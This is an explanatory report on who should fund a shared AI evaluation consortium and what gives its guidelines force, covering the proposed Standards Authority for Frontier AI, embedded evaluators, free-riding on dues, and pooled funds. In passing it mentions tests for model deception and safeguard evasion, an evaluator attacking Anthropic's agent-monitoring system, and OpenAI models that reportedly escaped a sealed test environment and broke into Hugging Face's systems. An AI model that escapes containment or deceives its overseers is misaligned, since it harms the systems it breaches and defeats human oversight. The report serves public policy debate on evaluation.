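# Who pays for a shared AI evaluation consortium, and what gives its guidelines force

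## What a consortium without legal power is, and who is building one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves without close guidance, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. These tests matter because the most capable general-purpose models can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or handling pathogens, and because developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do after training.

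Companies, researchers and governments have set up several shared bodies to evaluate AI systems or recommend how others should, and three of the largest developers are planning another. These bodies have no legal power to make a developer take part. It isn't settled who should pay for them or why anyone would follow their advice.

### What evaluators test, and who controls access

For decades the usual evaluation was a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model earns a single score. Benchmarks become outdated, some much faster than others. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) noted that the early Winograd Schema, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, stayed relevant for nearly a decade. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, had a harder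 successor by 2019. A good score is also weak evidence of how a model will do outside the test, since developers can end up fitting the model to the measure instead of the task.

Tests for dangerous abilities look more like experiments. An evaluator might put a model in a sealed computer environment, ask it to find and exploit a flaw in some software, and record how far it gets. Another might set up a task the model could finish by deceiving its user, and watch whether it does. This work takes specialists and a lot of computing power, and evaluators have to repeat it for each new model.

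Developers run many of these tests themselves. Government institutes run some, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent organisations, usually called third-party evaluators, run the rest, and there were few of them in 2023. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six that worked on large-scale risks as of that September. They could name a developer as partner for only one, the Alignment Research Center, which worked with Anthropic and OpenAI and whose evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR. They listed the partners of four others as unknown.

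The shortage of known partners is a sign of how much evaluators depend on developers for access to models. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, usually keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on its own servers. Outsiders reach the model through an interface that the company can filter, log or close. Evaluators need the company's consent to test a model before release or without its safety filters, and the company can set conditions on what they publish. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception because anyone can test them after release, but by then anyone can also misuse them, and the developer cannot take them back.

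A government can override this control, though so far it has done so ad hoc. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

### Four jobs for a consortium

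A consortium is a body, shared by several developers, evaluators or governments, that tests AI systems or issues guidelines for testing them. A guideline is a published recommendation on how to test, report or manage risk, which no law obliges anyone to follow. A body has statutory power if a law lets it compel conduct or punish those who don't comply. Without such a law, a consortium can advise, publish and expel members. Any further force has to come from levers, meaning outside consequences that hurt those who ignore a guideline or benefit those who follow it. For example, a government department might buy only tested models, or an insurer might charge more to cover untested ones.

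People who argue about "funding the consortium" often have different bodies in mind, because a consortium could do any of four jobs. These differ greatly in cost and in what they need from outside.

Running tests is the consortium's most expensive job. It must hire people the developers also want to hire, rent computing power, keep its systems secure enough to hold unreleased models, and repeat the work for each release. Above all, it needs access to the models. A developer can prevent testing by withholding a model, or leave too little time for it by handing the model over two days before launch.

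Writing guidelines costs the least of the four jobs. It takes a modest staff and volunteer experts, and membership dues can plausibly cover the expense. But guidelines change nothing until a buyer, a court, a legislature or the member companies themselves adopt them, and they are probably the easiest of the four outputs to ignore.

Approving evaluators means checking that a testing organisation is competent and free of conflicts of interest, which other industries call accreditation. Applicants' fees can pay for it. Approval has value only if someone rejects results from evaluators who lack it.

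Publishing results adds little to the cost of the tests. The consortium needs a contract, agreed before the test, that lets it publish bad results as well as good ones. It needs no further authority, because publication works by affecting a developer's reputation with customers, investors and the press. But a consortium that relies on developers for both money and access has strong reasons to publish less than it could.

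### The 2023 proposal

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues published an early and detailed plan for such a body. They proposed an international consortium of AI developers and third-party evaluators that would coordinate risk evaluations of frontier systems and use what it learned to produce standards. They argued that existing evaluators were few and not independent enough, that they spread their effort badly, and that the incentives were perverse. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get its next contract has a reason to be lenient in the current evaluation.

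Much of their case rested on coordination. Developers, evaluators and regulators all need to talk to one another, and the number of separate relationships grows quickly as more organizations join. Five developers, six evaluators and four regulators have 74 possible pairings across the three groups (30 between developers and evaluators, 20 between developers and regulators, and 24 between evaluators and regulators). If all fifteen deal with a central body instead, there are only 15 relationships. But a central body also concentrates influence. Whoever funds or staffs it gains influence over every relationship that passes through it, which no one has when the organizations deal with each other directly.

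Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued that third-party evaluators working with the leading developers seemed to look only at "extreme" risks, which earlier work had defined as those that could cause at least tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted evaluators to cover slower harms to large social systems too, such as supply chains, finance and international stability. A team of safety researchers had recently argued that developers should do most of the capability testing in-house, while the makers of applications tested for misuse and outsiders studied effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disagreed, holding that all three kinds of evaluation need third parties, and suggested that the division could look like an attempt to free the labs from responsibility. They had some stake in the question, since one of them worked at Apollo Research,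 which was on their own list of evaluators.

Their plan had five steps: gather feedback, do more research, hold workshops, write a final proposal and seek funding, and create the consortium. The 2026 plans addressed funding much earlier, mainly because the developers were now offering to provide it.

### Hassabis's essay and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI. His model was FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerages under federal supervision. He wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to attract first-rate technical staff and buy enough computing power for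 large-scale tests.

The standards body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that passes the thresholds counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open. Models below the thresholds, for instance from start-ups or universities, are exempt. Developers of frontier models then voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

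Hassabis meant the voluntary stage to be short. Once the tests had been shown to work, he wrote, formalisation "could quickly follow", and a frontier model would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. He also imagined the body coordinating a slowdown among developers if the danger warranted one. He therefore presented a consortium without legal power mainly as the first phase of one with it, and the case for the design depends on the second phase happening. Of the four jobs, Hassabis wanted the body to run tests, write guidelines and encourage a supply of outside auditors. He did not say whether it would publish its findings. In an interview with Axios, he added that independent experts should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

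According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of the two other leading American labs wanted different institutions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models and markets as leverage. All three men asked for some form of public authority, but the consortium their companies are now reportedly building has none.

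According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called publicly on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

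The three companies had wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, particularly since Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government took any further part.

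As 李 described the plan, the Authority would have four tasks:

- support third-party tests of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors

This work is mostly writing guidelines, plus approving evaluators. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also run its own tests. CAISI already runs some, but part of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources that testing frontier models now requires. The group had also not settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work, which greatly affects the budget.

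Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open models, although the Authority's standards could reach them later if their models crossed its thresholds. That is awkward for a body that hopes to set standards for a whole industry, but Meta's chief executive had lobbied against its predecessor and would have no obvious reason to join. The people the group had considered for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both names suggest that the pool of experts is small and that it would be hard to staff such a body with people who have no tie to a developer, an evaluator or the government's own testers. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on its lists.

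Competitors objected early. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs rules but wrote that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. His objection has some merit, because large companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a demanding certification process, while a small developer would have to hire them. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would answer part of the objection, but it would not help a small company that reaches the frontier or an open-model developer who had no say in the thresholds.

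By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Authority had launched. Neither the companies nor the press had given a budget, a cost-sharing formula, a list of members or the Authority's powers. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* reported that the standards would be voluntary, and Stan noted in September that the enforcement powers were still undefined. The most specific public statement about funding is still Hassabis's, in his essay, that it would come "mostly from industry", but he was writing about a body under federal oversight.

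Six developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also voluntarily pledged to the White House that they will each hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If they meet that deadline, they will probably choose their auditors before the Authority exists to say who is qualified.

### The bodies that already exist

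Several organizations already work in the Authority's field. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest to it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023 to work on safety practices and industry standards. Its founders are now planning a second industry body, which suggests that they, too, see a limit to what the Forum can do. 李 described the Authority as an attempt to create a body with more capacity to act, including a direct role in testing.

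The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of independent testing organisations, including METR, that works on shared conditions for third-party evaluation, such as what access an evaluator should have and how independent it must be from the developer. Its members do the testing, so they know the practical obstacles well, but the forum has no power over the companies whose models they need to test.

Governments have convened two more consortia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, opened a consortium on AI safety in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including developers, universities and civil society groups. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise to guidelines and measurement methods. NIST is publicly funded, but it does not regulate AI, and developers can decline its advice as freely as a trade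 association's.

The other is an international network of government institutes. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, and since late 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, partly to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model. The network cannot order a company to do anything, though some of the governments behind it can legislate, and the EU has done so.

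### Two problems

All of these bodies face some version of two problems. The first is that a body funded by the companies it judges may go soft on them by choosing easier tests, wording its findings gently, or never asking for the access it would need to find something bad. This drift towards the interests of the overseen is called capture, and it does not require bad faith. The second is that developers may ignore a body they do not have to obey, above all when they are in a hurry and its guideline would delay a release. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public worry, and that doing so may not solve the underlying problem.

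Funding and enforcement are harder to deal with together than apart. A regulator funded by industry fees can still be strict, because companies have to pay and cannot leave. Companies can leave a voluntary consortium, so one that becomes demanding enough to be useful risks losing both its income and its access to their models, unless the money comes from somewhere else or something outside the consortium deters companies from leaving.

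## Companies pay: membership dues and fees for tests

The companies whose models a consortium tests are the obvious ones to charge. They can pay dues into a shared body, or each can hire its own evaluator. With dues, each member has an incentive to let the others cover the cost. Direct hiring solves that problem, but it lets each developer choose who evaluates it.

### What the money buys

The first embedded assessments give some idea of the staff that testing requires. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work in a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access, so they can examine internal systems and interview staff as well as test finished models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents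 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These were small projects, and the evaluators on the OpenAI one could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

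Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. That would cost far more than a three-week visit. If it took ten people at each developer, and each person cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, covering five developers would cost $25 million a year, excluding computing. The headcount and the cost per person are guesses, but the total is probably the right order of magnitude for a modest programme.

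Computing costs depend on where the tests run. An outside evaluator has to rent machines or ask the developer for free use of its models. An embedded evaluator can use the developer's own machines and physical security, which shifts much of the expense to the developer. The developer's staff also spend time answering questions and negotiating terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce that burden.

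The largest published figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, or at least $400 million a year between them if spread evenly. The forecast investment could include training staff and building up a business, so it is a poor guide to the price of testing one model. But it suggests that a serious evaluation programme could cost much more than a trade association's usual budget.

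### Why charge the developers

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should pay for verification because they introduce the risk and profit from the product. They also cite an argument from the economist Steven Shavell's 1983 comparison of liability and safety regulation, that companies engaged in a risky activity usually know more about the risk than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

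A company weighs only the part of its product's harm that it expects to pay for. Its assets may be too small to cover a disaster, or the victims may be unable to prove who caused it. Say a test costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm, of which the developer expects to pay $6 million. Society would gain $20 million from the test, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it doesn't run the test. A rule that requires the test and bills the developer corrects this. The product's price then has to cover the cost of checking it, and products that need more checking cost more to bring to market.

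Medicine offers a precedent. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The agency still decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, but critics worry that relying partly on fees will put pressure on it to approve drugs quickly.

Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, but customers also benefit from the product, so this is a weak objection to charging developers. Flat fees are harder to defend because they would burden small companies most. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale.

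Shavell's reasoning supports charging developers, but not letting them choose the evaluator. If a developer knows the most about its own system, that is a reason to make it share what it knows. The reasoning also counts against voluntary funding, because a company that would spend too little on testing its own models has even less reason to fund tests that also benefit its competitors.

### Dues, and the temptation not to pay them

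Suppose a consortium's shared tests cost $40 million a year and are worth $15 million a year to each of five companies. The value might come from better testing methods, early warning of flaws that several models share, and a calmer public. If the consortium publishes its methods and findings, a company can free-ride, meaning it gets these benefits without paying for them.

If all five companies pay, each contributes $8 million and has a net gain of $7 million. The table shows what happens as members leave and the rest split the bill equally.

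| Companies paying | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Gain to each company that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8.0 million | $7.0 million | (none outside) |
| 4 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $13.3 million | $1.7 million | $15 million |
| 2 | $20.0 million | −$5.0 million | $15 million, if the tests go on |
| 1 | $40.0 million | −$25.0 million | $15 million, if the tests go on |

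A company that leaves the group of five raises its gain from $7 million to $15 million. The other four stay because each still gains $5 million. One of them can then leave too, raising its gain from $5 million to $15 million.

When only three companies are still paying, each has a reason to stay, because the tests would end without its payment. If one left, the other two would each have to pay $20 million for tests worth $15 million to them, so they would shut the tests down. The company that left would then lose its own gain of $1.7 million. If only two companies are paying, each loses $5 million a year and does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

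The number of companies needed to fund the tests is the cost of the tests divided by their value to one company, rounded up. If the tests cost 40 and are worth 15 to each company, the result is 2.67, so three companies are needed.

Having three payers is better than having no tests, because the five companies together still gain $35 million, the same as if everyone paid. But the two outsiders get $30 million of it, and the three payers share the other $5 million. Every company would rather be an outsider, so each has a reason to wait for others to join first, and the tests may start late or never. The group of three would also break up if the budget rose by more than $5 million, or if one payer decided that the tests were worth only $13 million to it.

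These invented numbers are simplified. Real companies differ in size, and a developer that valued the tests at $50 million would pay for them alone if it had to. That would secure funding for the tests but leave the consortium with a single funder. Companies may also pay for reasons unrelated to the tests, such as heading off legislation.

Still, the example somewhat resembles the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which has three founders and does not expect Meta to take part in its first evaluations. If the Authority's work improves public trust in AI generally, Meta will benefit without contributing. The founders could reserve some benefits for members, such as a seal or early access to the tests, but a safety guideline does the most good when everyone can use it. A compulsory levy would address free-riding directly, but it would require a law.

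When a consortium has barely enough paying members to survive, each one also has a great deal of power over it. In the example, any of the three payers can close the consortium by leaving, and would give up only $1.7 million a year. Delaying a major release would almost certainly cost a frontier developer more than that, so a developer could leave over a single demanding test.

### When the company hires its own judge

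Free-riding disappears when a company buys a test of its own model, because the company keeps most of the benefit, perhaps a report it can show to customers. This is the company-pays model, known in finance as issuer-pays. The developer chooses an evaluator and agrees with it on price, scope and terms of publication. After the evaluator tests the model and writes its report, the developer decides whether to hire it again.

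The client's decision about whether to renew affects every earlier step of the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator makes $5 million a year from a client that would renew for four more years after a mild report but leave after a harsh one. An honest, harsh report would cost the evaluator $20 million. Concern for its reputation would counter that incentive only if investors, customers or the public could recognise a lenient report and hold it against the company that bought it. The usual defence of the model is that nobody should want to buy a report from a firm known for leniency, but the buyers here are developers, and some of them may be happy with such a firm.

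Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard warning about companies paying for their own evaluations, and Kalkar and colleagues use them. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could take the same securities to another. The agencies gave top grades to securities built on risky subprime mortgages, and investors relied on those grades. When the housing market collapsed, these top-rated securities lost their value.

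Rating agencies had reputations too, and some had spent most of a century building them. Reputation failed as a check partly because years could pass between a bad grade and a default, and almost nobody could tell a lenient grade from an accurate one while house prices rose. AI evaluation has a similar problem. It may take years for anyone to discover that an evaluator missed a dangerous ability, and if nothing goes wrong, a careless evaluation looks the same as a careful one.

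Regulators had written credit ratings into the rules on what banks and other institutions could hold, so a AAA grade opened up a huge market. A good AI evaluation does not yet open a comparable market, so developers have less to gain from shopping for one. That could change if governments buy only tested models or insurers charge less to cover them. These measures would give a consortium's guidelines some force, but they would also make a lenient report more valuable. An arrangement in which companies pay for their own tests may therefore look tolerable while evaluation is voluntary but could get worse once sales or insurance rates depend on the result.

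### Embedded evaluators in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, so the question of who would pay arose almost immediately.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen Accenture as an independent evaluator of its models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as their developer intends, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic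 is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government money would be better, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither existed yet.

Accenture is also a large Anthropic customer, and Stanciuc reports that it already had the biggest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a deal under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models and the two companies would form a joint business group. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models that Faculty is to evaluate. A bad report could hurt Accenture's consulting business even if Anthropic never threatened to end the contract.

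The choice has some advantages. Accenture has revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees, which a small specialist firm might not. It also knows how businesses use AI in practice. But the people writing the reports work for Faculty, whose growth may depend heavily on this contract, and the size of its parent company does little to reduce that dependence.

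A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria that seem to conflict with the Accenture deal. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, nor depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Using several evaluators makes a lenient report easier to spot, because readers can compare it with stricter ones, but Anthropic still decides which organisations get access.

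Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms of the evaluation whether it pays the evaluator or only invites it. Changing who pays would remove only one source of pressure, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission for access.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets, including that embedded staff might take them to rivals.

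The companies' positions were changing quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. Stan also describes a contract that some laboratories already use, which lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

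Developers reasonably worry about secrets, because an embedded evaluator may see, often by accident, training details that a rival would pay a lot for. But the information a developer most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If the developer has the final say over the report, outsiders can't tell whether it cut a paragraph to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

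Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any cuts affected its conclusions. Readers still wouldn't see the removed evidence, but they would know if something important was missing. OpenAI's stated practice is fairly close to this proposal. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms is further from it, and applies to the evaluators in the weakest position to resist.

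The companies have discussed a safeguard that could make the money problem worse: barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets, but it would also leave the evaluator, or at least the team involved, with a single client. Losing that client would hurt more than losing one of twenty would hurt an auditor. The rule would do less damage if it applied only to individual staff and let their employer work for several developers.

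### Giving the money away in advance

A developer could try to solve the problem by setting aside money that it can't take back. The best-known test of this idea in the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta, then called Facebook, set aside money for the board in this way in 2019.

Under the *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), Facebook (now Meta) transferred money to a Delaware trust with an outside trust company as trustee. The trust owns a separate company that runs the Board. Facebook could not revoke the trust and gave up its interest in the money. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the trust's company, not Meta, holds the contracts with Board members, and that trustees with fixed terms must agree before a contract ends. Meta therefore can't sack a member over an unwelcome ruling.

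The 2019 agreement did not require Meta or any other party to contribute additional funds, except as its liability clauses provided. The parties have since restated the agreement, and the version the Oversight Board (2026) has published dates from December 2025.

Meta's first contribution to the Oversight Board was $130 million, meant to last six years. In 2022 the Board announced another $150 million. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The company's priorities then changed, and in April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. One option under discussion was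 for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

In May, Meta and the Oversight Board announced a settlement of sorts. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's operations through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the sum at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. Carozza closed by praising Meta's leadership in supporting an independent overseer. The praise may well have been sincere, but a co-chair would have had less need to offer it if the Board's income were secure.

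The Board has had some success. It made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and MediaPost reports that Meta carried out about 75% of them, although they were generally not binding. That figure is hard to interpret, because a company can accept many small recommendations and refuse the few that would cost it a lot. Depending on Meta for funding did not stop the Board from criticising the company's approach to moderation and fact-checking shortly before the latest funding arrived.

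The main lesson for an AI consortium is that an irrevocable gift protects an evaluator less as the evaluator gets closer to needing another. A permanent endowment would avoid this but is expensive. If a trust can safely spend 4% of its assets each year, the consortium with a $40 million budget would need $1 billion. The largest developers could afford that, since Anthropic expects to invest at least as much in embedded evaluation over five years. But a fixed endowment could fall behind if testing costs keep rising.

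Even if an evaluator were fully endowed, the developer would still control what it gets to evaluate. Platformer's sources said that Meta had been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions in the months before the funding talks became public. A similar slowdown would affect an AI evaluator more, because it cannot test an unreleased model that the developer declines to share, whereas the Board can still receive appeals from Meta's users.

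## Pooled funds that separate the payer from the choice of evaluator

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator if the money goes through a pooled fund. Several companies pay into the fund, and an administrator picks the evaluators, assigns them to companies and pays them. A company that dislikes its report can't punish the evaluator by ending the contract, because the evaluator's contract is with the fund.

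The six developers that promised the White House they would use external auditors will each hire their own rather than pay into a pool. Stan lists the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Evaluators have asked for more independence, though not necessarily for a pool. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with a developer and take no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could meet both conditions and still choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee and hire a different one the next year.

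### Collecting the money

A fund needs a fixed fee formula, because a company that negotiates its own contribution can also bargain over the tests. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie put this in the same range as the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company.

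Such a fee would grow with the industry without further negotiation, but capital spending is an awkward basis for it. A developer that rents computing power spends less on buildings and chips than one that owns data centres, even if their models are equally capable. A cloud company that builds data centres for both its customers and its own models would have to say how much of that spending counts towards the fee.

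Kalkar and colleagues would instead charge each company for the expected work, based on how many model families it has, how much it changes them, how much access the evaluators need and how complex the assessment is. Each company would then pay roughly what its evaluation costs, but it would also have a reason to describe a big update as small or to argue that evaluators need less access. A formula based on company size avoids that problem.

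Kalkar and colleagues would charge frontier developers first and later add businesses that use AI built by others, which would spread the cost over many more payers. They want a law that makes companies pay in advance, lets the fund collect unpaid fees, and sets rules for unspent balances and refunds.

The money goes to a fund administrator, a separately governed organisation inside the body that decides which evaluators are qualified. Neither AI companies nor evaluators have any part in running the administrator. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees. Independent auditors check its accounts every year and publish the results.

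The administrator divides the money among five accounts. The table describes each one and gives an invented split of the $40 million budget from the earlier example.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations of companies' systems and later monitoring | $22 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, second opinions and incident investigations | $8 million |
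| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for better tests, training and new evaluators | $4 million |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing overall findings | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits | $5 million |

With these amounts, the fund could repeat one evaluation in five at full price for $4.4 million and have $3.6 million left for incidents. The reserve needs protection because retests are easy to cut once a report exists, and neither the company nor the original evaluator is likely to want a second report that might contradict the first. Under the plan, the money is released when a documented trigger occurs, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator can veto a retest.

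### Choosing and paying the evaluator

An evaluator bids for a job by submitting a plan of the tests it would run. A committee checks that the plan is technically sound and that the bidder has the staff, expertise and security to carry it out, and compares prices only among the bids that pass. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition in which price is not the only factor. Committee members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The company can object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.

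The administrator pays in stages: when the evaluator finishes collecting data, when it delivers a package of evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment. Before accepting the work, the administrator checks only that certified people did it and that they followed the approved plan or justified their changes. Evaluators earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Kalkar and colleagues propose withholding the findings from the administrator, in case they affect its impartiality.

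Paying in stages removes the reward for leniency, but a careless evaluator who follows the plan still earns as much as a careful one. The proposed remedy is a later quality review, in which the body that designates evaluators would examine a mix of randomly chosen jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that had drawn credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that failed repeatedly could lose its designation. The reviews would also influence who gets future work. They depend on reviewers recognising a bad evaluation, which is hard in a field with few validated methods.

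Developers could reasonably object to being assigned an evaluator they don't know, because they would lose the chance to pick one they trust to keep their secrets. The committee would check a bidder's security before awarding the work, but the developer would still bear most of the loss if the committee misjudged it. Developers would probably push harder for control over publication if they couldn't choose their evaluator.

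Another difficulty is that there may be too few evaluators. If only two organisations can run a certain biological test and one of them has a conflict, the committee has no real choice. The grants for new entrants are meant to fix this, but building a specialist team takes years. Kalkar and colleagues have some stake in such grants, since all four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation.

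### A clearinghouse with optional fees

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditing firms and assign them to developers. Companies that opt in would pay a fee, which would help finance the auditors, including new firms. The clearinghouse would act as a neutral go-between, so developers and auditors wouldn't choose each other.

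| | Kalkar and colleagues | Garcia and Siegel Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies, under a legal duty | Companies that opt in |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify | A designation body, public or private | The federal clearinghouse |
| Who assigns the evaluator | A committee under a separately governed administrator | The federal clearinghouse |
| Help for new evaluators | Open, time-limited grants | Part of the fee-funded market |

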